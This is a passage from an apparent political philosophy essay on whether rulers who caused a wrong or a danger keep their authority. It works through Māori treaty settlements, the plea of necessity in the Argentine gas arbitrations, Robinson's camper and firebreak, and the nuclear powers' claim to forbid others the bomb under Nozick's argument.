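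We then have to explain how a war in 1863 could wrong somebody born in 1990. Perhaps each generation of officials that refuses to make amends commits a new wrong. Waldron himself now accepts that failure to return or compensate can create further debts, and that supersession does not cancel those already built up. Lambrecht discusses the claims of individuals and notes that group claims raise their own complications. But Waikato's case is easier in one respect, because the claimant in 1995 was a tribe that had existed in 1863. Its claim therefore did not depend on who would have been born without the war.

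The philosopher Esme Murdock argues that settler colonial injustice is continuous, and that talk of supersession confines both the injustice and Indigenous nations to a past that nobody can recover. Waldron replies that a continuing injustice would show only that supersession has not yet happened, not that it never could. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on the wrong. The troops left long ago, and the Crown has given some redress for the land. But if the northern chiefs kept the right to govern their own people, the Crown infringes that right every day it claims to be the only lawmaker, so the wrong has grown with time.

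### Repair as a source of legitimacy

If a state can still owe reparation for old wrongs, making it might strengthen the state's claim to rule. Galoob and Winter (2019), in *Injustice, Reparation, and Legitimacy*, argue that a state's wrongdoing can undermine its legitimacy and that reparation can bolster it. They think many leading theories, including Simmons's, cannot easily explain this. On a consent theory, my consent gives the state authority over me. The state's theft from my neighbour does not obviously cancel that consent, and repaying her does not secure anyone else's.

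Repair may matter because the ruler has to admit wrongdoing to make it. When the Crown apologised to Waikato, it admitted that it was answerable to people it had once called rebels. It had punished other people for theft while defending its possession of everything it had confiscated, and the apology ended that defence. A government that does this seems better placed to ask for cooperation than one that denies it did anything wrong.

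The terms also matter, because the government that owed redress set many of the rules for providing it. In 1994 it announced a total limit of one billion dollars for all treaty settlements, which Māori gatherings around the country rejected. It also chose which groups it would negotiate with, and its Parliament had to pass each settlement into law. A thief who gives back a thirtieth of what he took, under rules he largely wrote himself, has not clearly earned anyone's obedience. Still, Waikato's leaders bargained hard and could have walked away. The settlement probably improved the Crown's standing with Waikato over the land, but it could not settle the question of sovereignty, which was not part of the agreement.

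Cnut made gestures of repair as well. Danish raiders had killed Ælfheah, the archbishop of Canterbury, in 1012, and in 1023 Cnut had the archbishop's body moved with great ceremony from London to Canterbury. He also attended the consecration of a church at Assandun, where he had beaten Edmund. The English may well have valued these acts, but Cnut does not seem to have returned any of the money he had extorted, and the army tax continued.

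### What a ruler's origin can show

A wrongful origin alone doesn't prove that a government is illegitimate today. Some philosophers think that judging a government by how it began commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief or an institution because of where it came from. A guess can be correct, and thieves' descendants can run an honest court. But origins can matter in two ways that don't involve this mistake.

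How a ruler gained power can affect what it owes, even if it now governs well. A stolen car may run perfectly, but the theft still determines who should have the keys. Similarly, Waikato's claim never depended on showing that New Zealand's government works badly.

The other concerns evidence. Rulers often cite people's acceptance of their authority as evidence that it is legitimate, and the history of that acceptance can show whether it counts as evidence at all. Rossi and Argenton (2020), in *Property, Legitimacy, Ideology*, develop this idea from Williams's critical theory principle. Their example is the argument, associated with Nozick, that a capitalist state is legitimate if it could arise without violating anyone's property rights. The argument relies on a common feeling that strong private property rights come before any state. Rossi and Argenton use history and anthropology to argue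 that states did much to create this feeling, so it cannot support a case for the state.

Their reasoning does not show that the belief is false. They compare the belief to a glowing referee's report written by the paper's own author. The paper may be excellent, but an editor should ignore the report. Anyone defending the belief therefore needs reasons from a different source.

The debts from Cnut's rule in England have lapsed, because nobody alive today can show what they lost through the levy of 1018. Taxpayers at the time had an excellent claim to their money. The evidence that his subjects accepted him is still doubtful. A book written for his widow, Emma, and in praise of her describes most of his subjects as willing to die with him. An archbishop in his service wrote the code that records the councillors' promise to love him. His subjects may have been content with his rule, but we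 have hardly any opinions from people who were free to say otherwise.

In New Zealand, the Crown still owes redress for past wrongs, though it has provided some. The belief that Māori ceded sovereignty in 1840 is also suspect, because for generations the Crown's officials, courts and schools presented the English text as the treaty, although most of the chiefs had signed the Māori text. The Crown therefore cannot use the wide acceptance of that belief as proof of its title.

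The Crown has better arguments. Māori vote in its elections and sit in its Parliament, and the country needs courts and hospitals. These facts give considerable support to the Crown's power to govern, but less to its exclusive authority over Māori communities, because a country can have courts and hospitals without one body making every decision. In 2014 Parliament gave up the Crown's ownership of Te Urewera, a large forest that had been a national park, and made the land a legal person. A board manages the land, and the tribe Tūhoe now holds most of the board's seats.

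## Argentina's plea of necessity and emergencies of one's own making

The Crown's debt to Waikato comes from a war that ended in the 1860s. Governments also face urgent emergencies that they helped to cause, and they often claim that the emergency frees them from earlier promises. Under international law, a state's own part in causing the emergency counts against such a claim.

In March 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and spilled oil that threatened the coast. When other measures failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the oil still on board. States may not normally bomb foreign ships, but no government protested. If a faulty British lighthouse had sent the tanker onto the rocks, Britain would have had the same reason to burn the oil and a stronger duty to do so. But it could hardly have claimed that the emergency released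 it from paying the ship's owners for what it destroyed.

### The rule on necessity

The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts rules for the United Nations, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 25, a state can plead necessity to excuse the breach of an obligation only if nothing else would protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. Even then, a state cannot use the plea if the obligation itself excludes it, or if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

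The Commission kept the plea narrow because states had abused it. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law.

Almost any government has done something that made its emergency a little worse, so the plea's availability depends on how large a contribution bars it. The Commission's commentary requires one that is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". The rule is more lenient for a ship's captain or other state agent who breaks an obligation in order to save lives in his care. He loses his excuse only if the situation is "due to" the state's conduct, and the commentary gives priority to saving the lives. A state seeking to protect its finances or its rivers must meet the stricter standard.

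Article 27 limits what a state gains from a successful plea. The state must comply with its obligation again when, and to the extent that, the necessity ends. The article also leaves open whether the state must compensate those who suffered a loss. The Commission included this because a state might otherwise shift the burden of defending its own interests onto an innocent country.

### Hungary's unfinished dam

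In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube, with the main works at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. Many Hungarians came to fear for the river's wetlands and Budapest's drinking water. Their government stopped work in 1989 and announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty, pleading ecological necessity. That October, Czechoslovakia diverted the river into a canal on its own territory.

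The dispute led to the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). The judges accepted that international law allows a plea of necessity and that protecting the environment can be an essential interest. But they found that the dangers Hungary described were too uncertain or too distant, and that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them. They added that even if the emergency had been real, Hungary could not have relied on it, because it had "helped, by act or omission to bring about" the situation. Hungary had signed the treaty, asked in 1983 for the work to go more slowly, asked in early 1989 for it to go faster, and suspended it three months later.

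Hungary had not endangered anyone in the way a racketeer does, since the dam at Nagymaros was never built. The judges seem to have held Hungary to its earlier choices more than they blamed it for creating a peril. They also ruled that Hungary's breach did not give Czechoslovakia the right to divert the river. The part of the judgment most relevant to a protector that causes danger may be the statement that a state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

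### The collapse of the peso

In 1991, after years of ruinous inflation, Argentina fixed the peso by law at one American dollar. It was also selling its state industries. To attract foreign buyers for the gas network, it promised that gas companies could calculate their charges in dollars and adjust them twice a year in line with American prices. CMS, a Michigan energy company, bought almost 30 per cent of TGN, which runs gas pipelines.

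The fixed rate ended the inflation but made Argentine exports expensive, especially after Brazil devalued its currency in 1999. The government went on borrowing in dollars through a long recession. In December 2001 it restricted bank withdrawals. Dozens of people died in the unrest that followed, the president resigned, and the country stopped paying most of its foreign lenders.

On 6 January 2002 Argentina passed an emergency law that ended the fixed rate and converted gas charges into pesos at one peso to the dollar. By the middle of the year a dollar cost more than three pesos. A pipeline company that had charged ten dollars now received ten pesos, worth about three dollars, and might still owe its lenders dollars. But if Argentina had kept its promise, gas bills would have more than tripled in a year when over half the population fell below the official poverty line.

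Investors brought dozens of claims. CMS and three other American energy companies, LG&E, Enron and Sempra, filed theirs under a 1991 treaty between the United States and Argentina. Their cases went to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), an arbitration body attached to the World Bank. All four tribunals found that Argentina had broken promises protected by the treaty, but they disagreed about whether necessity excused Argentina.

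| Company | Ruling on necessity | Sum awarded, in US dollars | Later decision on annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | Rejected, May 2005 | 133.2 million | September 2007: criticised the ruling on necessity but left it and the sum standing |
| LG&E | Accepted for a limited period, October 2006 | 57.4 million (July 2007) | None |
| Enron | Rejected, May 2007 | 106.2 million | July 2010: annulled the ruling on necessity and the damages |
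| Sempra | Rejected, September 2007 | 128.25 million | June 2010: annulled the whole award |

The CMS arbitrators found that the crisis was severe but fell short of total economic and social collapse. They found that foreign events had added to it, but that government policies going back to the 1980s, which grew worse in the 1990s, had contributed significantly. No single administration was to blame, and the arbitrators held the state responsible for all of them. The Enron and Sempra tribunals similarly thought that the causes were partly domestic and partly foreign, and that the domestic part was large enough to bar the plea.

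The LG&E tribunal said the investors had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis. It also said the government had tried to make the crisis less severe. It excused Argentina from liability for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, almost seventeen months, and made LG&E bear its own losses for that time. Argentina had to pay only for the harm it did outside those dates.

### Why similar facts gave opposite results

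The choice of arbitrators does not fully explain why the tribunals disagreed. The Chilean lawyer Francisco Orrego Vicuña chaired all three tribunals that rejected the plea, but two of the three LG&E arbitrators also sat on those tribunals, Francisco Rezek on CMS and Albert Jan van den Berg on Enron.

The burden of proof is part of the explanation. When a crisis has many causes, a party that must prove what caused it will often fail. The LG&E tribunal placed this burden on the investors. The other tribunals found enough evidence in Argentina's economic history to count the country's own policies against its plea.

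The tribunals also disagreed about which rule to apply. Article XI of the investment treaty allowed each country to take measures necessary for public order or its essential security interests, and did not mention contribution. The LG&E tribunal began with that article and used the Commission's Article 25 as support. The others treated the two articles as roughly the same test, so Argentina's contribution to the crisis counted against it under both.

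ICSID's *CMS Gas Transmission Co. v. Argentina* records that in September 2005 Argentina asked for the CMS award to be annulled. The committee that heard the request included James Crawford, who had guided the Commission's articles to completion. It concluded that the tribunal had confused two different rules. If Article XI applied, Argentina had not broken the treaty, so it had nothing to excuse and no compensation to pay under the treaty. But such committees cannot annul an award for ordinary mistakes of law, only for a few serious defects, such as a tribunal manifestly exceeding its powers or failing to give reasons. IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2018) notes that the committee upheld one of Argentina's claims, but that claim concerned a different part of the treaty, so Argentina still owed the full sum.

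Three years later, the Sempra committee treated the same confusion much more severely, annulling the award on the ground that the tribunal had failed to apply Article XI. The Enron committee looked more closely at contribution and objected that the tribunal had relied on an economist's account of the crisis without deciding what "contributed" means in law. The word might cover any policy that turns out badly, or it might require some fault by the state. In 2011 the tribunal in a case brought by the Italian company Impregilo held that well-meant but mistaken policies could be enough.

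Government policy plays some part in nearly every financial crisis, so if contributing to the crisis is enough to defeat the plea, the plea will hardly ever succeed. Argentina, for example, had adopted its fixed exchange rate to end an earlier disaster, and foreign investors had welcomed it. But if only deliberate or reckless conduct counts, a state can follow risky policies for years and pass the losses to others when they fail.

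The dispute is less troubling if the state has to pay whether or not its plea succeeds. ICSID's CMS tribunal held that, even if it had accepted the plea, Argentina would still have owed compensation under Article 27. Otherwise, it reasoned, one party to a treaty would bear the whole cost of protecting the other party's essential interests. The LG&E tribunal made the investors bear that cost for seventeen months, though they seem to have contributed even less to the crisis than the government had.

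### The camper and the firebreak

Criminal lawyers have discussed the same problem with simpler examples. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, describes a man whose camper has a faulty muffler that starts a forest fire. To keep the fire from reaching a town, he burns a firebreak across land that isn't his. If somebody else had started the fire, he would have a good defence to arson. In several American states at the time, he would have lost that defence because he contributed to the danger, even if he was not at fault.

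Robinson thinks this is a mistake. Society wants anyone who can save the town to do so, including the man who started the fire. If a neighbour helped him burn the same field, it would be strange if the neighbour's act were legally justified and his were a crime. The owner of the field, who might care more about his crop than about the townspeople, could then lawfully stop the man who started the fire but not the neighbour.

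His solution is to judge the two acts separately. Burning the firebreak remains justified, but the man may be liable for starting the fire, and his liability for the burned field depends on his state of mind when he started it. If he wanted an excuse to burn an enemy's farm, he is liable for intentionally destroying it. If he only knew that someone might have to burn it, he is liable for recklessness. If he did not foresee this and had no reason to, he is liable only for whatever offence he committed in starting the fire. He also has a strong incentive to put things right, since he may be liable for the town if it burns, either for starting the fire or for failing to act when he had a duty to do so "because he created the danger".

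Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, goes further and denies that there is any theoretical problem here. He argues that a person can act wrongly at one time and blamelessly later, and that the second judgement does not change the first. He thinks the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal statutes, comes close to getting this right. Robinson was more critical of the Code, because under one of its rules a man who carelessly starts a fire can lose his defence, while a man who starts it on purpose seems to keep it. According to Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, most theorists agree with Robinson that people who cause the conditions for their own defence should keep it, but criminal law mostly still denies it to people who contrive those conditions.

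On Robinson's approach, a prince who raids a neighbour's port to provoke a war may still defend his subjects when the enemy fleet arrives. But he is responsible for the raid and for the deaths he intended or foresaw when he ordered it. This allows the subjects to be defended without excusing the prince.

This approach works less well if nobody can try the prince for the raid. A prosecutor can charge the camper with starting the fire, but few rulers have faced a court for provoking a war. If a ruler's later act is justified and nobody can hold him responsible for the earlier one, he keeps whatever he gained by causing the danger. The stricter rule in Article 25 may therefore suit governments better than individuals like the camper.

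Even under the stricter rule, Argentina could in practice protect its people from higher gas bills, but it had to pay the investors for doing so. The CMS tribunal said it would be "utterly unrealistic" to order Argentina to restore the old system of gas charges, and CMS had not asked for such an order.

That debt is easier to explain by what CMS gave up for Argentina's benefit than by any earlier wrong on Argentina's part. The fixed exchange rate did not wrong CMS, which had bought its shares while the rate was in force, and nobody adopted it in order to break promises to gas companies. People can owe such debts without being at fault. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation*, a well-known Minnesota case from 1910, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The court thought the crew had acted sensibly but still made the shipowner pay. If a blameless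 shipowner has to pay for using someone else's property in an emergency, a party that caused the emergency has even less ground for refusing.

### When officials make someone less safe

By contrast, American constitutional law sometimes treats the state's creation of a danger as a reason for it to protect people from that danger. *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) concerned Joshua DeShaney, a four-year-old boy in Wisconsin. Social workers had received repeated reports that his father was beating him but left him at home, and a final beating caused permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not generally require the state to protect people from private violence. It said that the state had played no part in creating the dangers Joshua faced and had not made him more vulnerable to them.

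Lower courts inferred that the answer might be different if the state had done these things, and developed a doctrine of state-created danger. In *Wood v. Ostrander*, decided the same year, a Washington State trooper arrested a drunk driver and impounded his car. According to the passenger, Linda Wood, the trooper left her alone in a high-crime area at 2:30 a.m. She accepted a ride from a stranger, who raped her. A federal appeals court allowed her to sue the trooper. She could argue that he owed her protection because he had put her in danger, even though he had no general duty to drive women home at night.

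The doctrine is narrow, and courts disagree about it. The official must usually have done something that made the person less safe, since failing to help isn't enough. Many courts also require conduct bad enough to "shock the conscience", which excludes ordinary carelessness. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers Texas declined to adopt the doctrine. The doctrine also doesn't remove the moral difficulty in Joshua's case, since the state had taken on the job of protecting children and people may have relied on it.

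Still, courts that accept the doctrine hold that an official who creates a danger can owe a duty to the victim because of it. Leaving Linda Wood in a dangerous place did not give the trooper a right to her obedience. If he had come back and offered to protect her for a fee, he would have been like the boatman who pushed the swimmer in.

### What someone who caused a danger may still claim

These rules suggest that a protector who causes a danger can have a duty to contain it and a further duty to pay for the harm, but that he loses the right to cite the danger as a reason to be given more freedom than he had before.

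The principle has to distinguish acting against the danger from profiting from it. The camper may burn the strip of land needed to stop the fire, but he may not sell the farmer's timber or keep the field when the fire is out. Similarly, under international law, even a state with a valid plea of necessity must resume its obligations as the emergency passes. The CMS tribunal noted that Argentina's own witnesses had described the crisis as subsiding by the end of 2002, although the measures against gas companies remained in force. A protector who controls the danger can control how long it lasts, so he should not decide when it is over.

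The principle is harder to apply when lives are at stake. Suppose a government's reckless policies have left its hospitals without medicine, and it can buy some only by missing a payment to a foreign bank. It would be wrong to let patients die because their ministers were to blame for the shortage. The patients' need can justify buying the medicine without excusing the ministers, and the government can still pay the bank later. The Commission's more lenient rule for saving lives lends some support to this view. The principle should limit what a culprit gains for himself without stopping him from helping people he has endangered.

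Another difficulty with the duty to pay is that the people who pay often did not cause the danger. Argentine taxpayers, some of whom had lost their savings, had to compensate foreign shareholders for decisions made by former ministers. In October 2013 the government settled five unpaid awards, including the one to CMS, largely with bonds and at a discount. Treating the state as one continuous party prevents a government from refusing to pay investors because the guilty ministers have left office, but it does not make those ministers pay. If rulers can make their subjects pay instead, the duty may do little to discourage them from causing danger.

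Having a duty to contain a danger also doesn't mean the culprit is the best person to do it. If the camper is drunk, he should call the fire brigade, tell them where the fire started and keep out of their way. He can fulfil his duty by paying for their work.

The comparison with political authority is limited because neither the law of necessity nor criminal law gives anyone a right to rule. The first excuses a state's breach of an obligation to another state, and the second determines whether someone is liable for a harm. If the CMS tribunal had accepted Argentina's plea, CMS might have received less money, but Argentina would not have gained new authority over its citizens. Losing the plea did not make its government illegitimate either. A measure that is unlawful towards a foreign company can be part of a sound policy at home, and elected officials may be fully entitled to adopt it. Paying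 compensation would not have been enough to secure their authority, just as the Crown's settlement with Waikato left the question of sovereignty open.

Even a perfect defence gives the camper only the permission to coerce that the gang had when it fought off the arsonists. In Robinson's account, the fire justifies anyone in burning the firebreak. So the townspeople may burn one of their own, and the fact that the camper is already burning his gives him no right to forbid theirs.

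## The nuclear powers and the right to forbid others the bomb

The camper would have a better objection if the townspeople also wanted to drive cars with faulty mufflers through the dry forest. He could truthfully say that one more such car might start another fire, but they could ask why he was still driving his.

The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China own nearly all the world's nuclear warheads and object to other countries getting them. Somebody probably ought to stop the bomb from spreading, but that gives the five at most permission to coerce others. Exclusive authority would also entitle them to keep their own bombs, and a country that built one would wrong them by disobeying.

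### The American plan of 1946

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier who spoke for the American government at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, from uranium mines to plants that could make bomb material. It would license harmless uses and send inspectors anywhere. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

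The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet government objected that under Baruch's plan it would have to open its mines and factories to an authority dominated by America's friends, while the United States kept its bombs until it was satisfied with everyone else's conduct. Even after the United States gave up its bombs, its engineers would still know how to build them.

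Each government wanted the other to go first. The Soviet objection was good, even though Stalin was secretly building a bomb, which his scientists tested in August 1949. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its whole arsenal, then about nine bombs, before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The Americans did little to earn trust either. In July 1946, during the talks, they exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands.

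Under Baruch's plan, which never took effect, the authority would eventually have forbidden the bomb to the United States too, so he claimed only a temporary privilege for his country. But the United States, which controlled the danger, would have had a large say in when that privilege ended.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the end of 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear bombs. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. To prevent this, governments negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

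The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it isn't diverting material from its reactors to weapons. In exchange, it keeps the right to civil nuclear energy, and countries that have the technology agree to share it. Under Article VI, all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament.

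These promises are unequal. An inspector can count the fuel rods in a Brazilian reactor next week, but Article VI has no deadline, and a government can negotiate for decades. The IAEA can report a state that cheats to the Security Council, but each of the five states that kept the bomb has a veto there and can block action against itself. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto in such cases because a guilty state could use it to escape punishment.

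India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three now have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested its first bomb three years later.

### Security assurances and the Budapest Memorandum

A country that gives up the bomb may worry that someone will use one against it. In 1995 the United States, Russia, Britain and France each declared that it would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unless such a country joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking it or its allies. China promised unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first or against any non-nuclear state.

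Diplomats call these promises negative security assurances. They offer safety from the promiser's own weapons, much as the gang offers the shopkeeper safety from the gang. The resemblance is closest when the promise has conditions. In 2010 the Obama administration limited the American assurance to countries that were keeping their obligations under the treaty, and officials said this excluded Iran and North Korea. An excluded country faced the possibility of an American nuclear attack, which it could reduce by giving up its own programme. China's promise has no such condition.

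The best-known test of such assurances is Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow kept the means to launch them. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and received fuel for its power reactors and American aid. In Budapest, in December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and, with the usual exception, not to use nuclear weapons against it. They also promised to ask the Security Council to help if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but they did not promise to defend it themselves. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

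Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. It vetoed Security Council resolutions against both. Sergei Lavrov, its foreign minister, has argued that the memorandum obliged Russia only to refrain from using nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but this ignores its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force. Russia has so far kept the nuclear promise. It has fired conventionally armed Oreshniks, a new type of missile that can also carry nuclear warheads, at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

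Russia's nuclear weapons have still affected the war. On the day of the invasion, President Putin warned outsiders that interfering would bring consequences they had never seen in their history. Western governments sent Ukraine weapons but kept their own troops out of the fighting, largely because they feared a nuclear war with Russia, the country to which Ukraine had sent its warheads.

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons because Russia would otherwise be tempted to retake it. Russia's later invasion makes his warning look prescient, but it doesn't prove that the weapons would have saved Ukraine. Ukraine would have needed to gain control of the warheads and maintain them with a collapsing economy and little foreign support, and Russia might have attacked while it was trying.

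Russia's assurance in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum that it would respect Ukraine's borders was poor compensation for the nuclear weapons Ukraine gave up. Russia, the United States and Britain already had a duty under the United Nations Charter not to invade Ukraine, so they were mostly promising to do what they were already bound to do. Repeating the duty may have been useful, since it gave other countries one more reason to object if it was broken. The reactor fuel Ukraine received was better compensation because Russia could not take it back when it invaded in 2014.

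### Nozick's dominant protection agency

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick offers perhaps the best argument that a powerful body may forbid others to do what it does itself, even without their consent. He was answering anarchists who thought any state must violate rights by suppressing its competitors. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, divides the argument into three stages.

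In the first stage, people in a place without government pay private agencies to protect them. In the second, one agency defeats its rivals in the area, or the agencies join in a federation that acts as one. Some people, whom Nozick calls independents, still prefer to enforce their own rights. One of them might dream that a client of the agency stole his horse, and set out to punish the man. In the third stage, the agency stops him. Nozick thinks people have a right not to be punished by unreliable methods, and that the agency's clients have asked it to defend this right for them.

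But the independent may now be unable to defend himself against the agency's clients, including any who really have stolen from him. Nozick argues that the agency must therefore compensate him by protecting him against its own clients, for less than the usual fee if necessary. By doing this for every independent it restrains, the agency comes close to being a minimal state.

Nozick doesn't give the agency any right that the independent lacks. Anyone, including the independent, may stop others from using an unreliable method of punishment. The agency differs only in being strong enough to stop everyone. Bader, in *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state*, calls this a de facto monopoly, which rests on strength, whereas a de jure monopoly would require a special right. Bader thinks that a state without consent can have only a de facto monopoly. It may enforce duties that people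 already have, such as the duty not to murder, but it has no authority to create new ones.

Bader denies that this means might makes right. Reasonable people disagree about which procedures are fair, and the strongest agency's view prevails in practice, but its strength doesn't make that view true. The agency may forbid only procedures it can reasonably consider unreliable, and it must leave alone an independent whose methods are known to be sound.

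Other libertarians have fiercely opposed Nozick's argument. The economist Murray Rothbard objected that if fear of another person's risky conduct can justify force, it can justify almost any tyranny. Warren agrees, and points out that Nozick would let the agency ban a procedure merely because it doesn't know how reliable the procedure is. The legal theorist Randy Barnett objected that paying someone for a violation of his rights doesn't make the violation permissible. Warren thinks this slightly misreads Nozick, who held that in certain risky cases compensation prevents a violation from occurring. But Warren still rejects the principle, because Nozick himself started from the idea that only consent permits crossing the boundaries set by a person's rights.

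### Whether the argument covers the nuclear powers

A bomb endangers people who haven't agreed to the risk, so Nozick's concern with risk seems to apply to it even more strongly than to private punishment. If a dictator is building one, his neighbours can object before he uses it. The five recognized nuclear powers could say that they act as Nozick's dominant protective agency does, using a right that everyone has but only they are strong enough to enforce.

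If everyone has this right, however, Mexico has it against the United States. An American missile fired by mistake could start a war that ruined Mexican harvests, and Mexicans have no vote on how American officers handle warnings of an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. People in other countries had depended on his guess and had good reason to call the Soviet procedure unreliable, but none of them could shut it down.

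Nozick assumes that the agency considers its own procedures reliable. That assumption does little harm if the agency mostly catches thieves, but an agency that is a large source of the risk is judging its own case. The independents may be right that its methods are worse than theirs. Nozick's principles would then entitle them to forbid those methods, which they tolerate only because they are weaker than the agency. So his argument can permit the five nuclear powers to stop a reckless newcomer, but it can't justify their own weapons to the people those weapons endanger.

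The treaty's dividing line would also be a strange test of reliability. In October 1966, during the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. Sweden, a stable democracy, had spent years studying how to build a bomb and then gave up the idea. The treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested a bomb in time, and Sweden would have qualified if it had done the same. Under Bader's version of the argument, the five would have to leave Sweden alone if it could show that its controls were sound.

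A defender of the five could answer that the danger lies in the number of nuclear states, however careful each one is, and that any limit has to exclude somebody. That is a fair reason to keep the number low, but it doesn't show which countries should have the bomb. The five are allowed it because they already had it during the treaty negotiations, and no one could take it from them.

Nozick himself suggests a limit that would make it harder to justify forbidding the bomb. In a passage on preemptive attack, he proposes that we should not prohibit an act that will do harm only if the agent later makes another major decision to do wrong, unless he is already planning the wrong. Buying a rifle is an example. A bomb can do harm without that later decision, since thieves may steal it or a frightened officer may misread a screen, so the limit doesn't fully protect a country that builds one. But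 it counts against bombing a country merely because it might build one and might then use it.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows that Rothbard's worry was reasonable. The American and British governments said that Iraq might be hiding weapons of mass destruction and rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors had found no such programme and asked for more time. The invaders found none either. In this case, a rule that lets the strong act on insufficient information let them act on a mistake, and Iraqis suffered far more from it than the governments that made it.

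The five recognised nuclear powers have also helped create the demand for nuclear weapons that they want to suppress. The Soviet Union built its bomb because the United States had one, and China began its programme after American nuclear threats in the 1950s. The five may still contain the danger, just as a camper who starts a wildfire may burn a firebreak to stop it, but they owe more to the countries they restrain because they helped create that danger.

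### Whether the nuclear powers compensate the others

Nozick says that a person is fully compensated for a loss when he is no worse off than he would have been without it. How well the five nuclear powers meet this condition depends partly on the baseline, which should exclude the threat they themselves pose. Otherwise, their promise not to carry out that threat would count as compensation. Their negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, therefore contribute little. The benefit from civil nuclear technology varies by country. A country with a large nuclear industry gains a good deal from trade in fuel and equipment, while one with no reactors gains mainly from IAEA programmes in medicine and farming.

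Even this benefit has become harder to describe as a reward for giving up the bomb. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear equipment, at American urging, agreed to sell it to India for civil use, although India had tested bombs and never joined the treaty. India thus obtained much of what other countries had been promised for renouncing the bomb.

America's allies get something closer to what Nozick had in mind. Japan, Germany and others rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and this may well leave them safer than having their own bombs would. But Nozick's agency has to protect the independents from its own clients, and few countries outside these alliances have such protection. An ally may also doubt the promise, as several European governments now seem to. SIPRI reports that in 2025 they showed interest in supplementing the American arrangements with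 French and British ones.

The greatest benefit a country gets from renouncing the bomb may come from a rival that renounces it too, rather than from the five recognised nuclear powers. Argentina and Brazil both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and each had reason to fear the other's. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and later both joined the NPT. A farmer in southern Brazil is safer because Argentina has no bomb, but Argentina gave him that safety in return for Brazil's own restraint, so the United States can't claim to have provided it as compensation.

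Some countries may therefore be no worse off without the bomb, but the five nuclear powers have only partly compensated them for being kept without it. Disarmament would do most to make up the rest. If the five gave up their weapons, the countries they restrain would no longer be at a disadvantage to them, and the restraint would apply to the five as well.

### The case for a small number of nuclear states

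A world with fewer nuclear-armed states is probably safer, whether or not the five recognized nuclear powers deserve their special status. If *n* countries have the bomb, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could fight a nuclear war. Today's nine make 36 pairs, and the twenty-five that Kennedy feared would make 300. Most of these pairs would never quarrel, but each new arsenal also adds officers who might misread a warning and weapons that someone might steal.

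The political scientist Kenneth Waltz disagreed. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that the bomb makes governments cautious because even a weak opponent could destroy their cities, and that a slow spread might therefore make war less likely. India and Pakistan provide evidence for both views. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to SIPRI, probably have nuclear roles. The two sides then took steps to avoid escalation, as Waltz would have expected. But having the bomb had not kept them from fighting, and it is unwise to rely on every pair of nuclear rivals always being careful.

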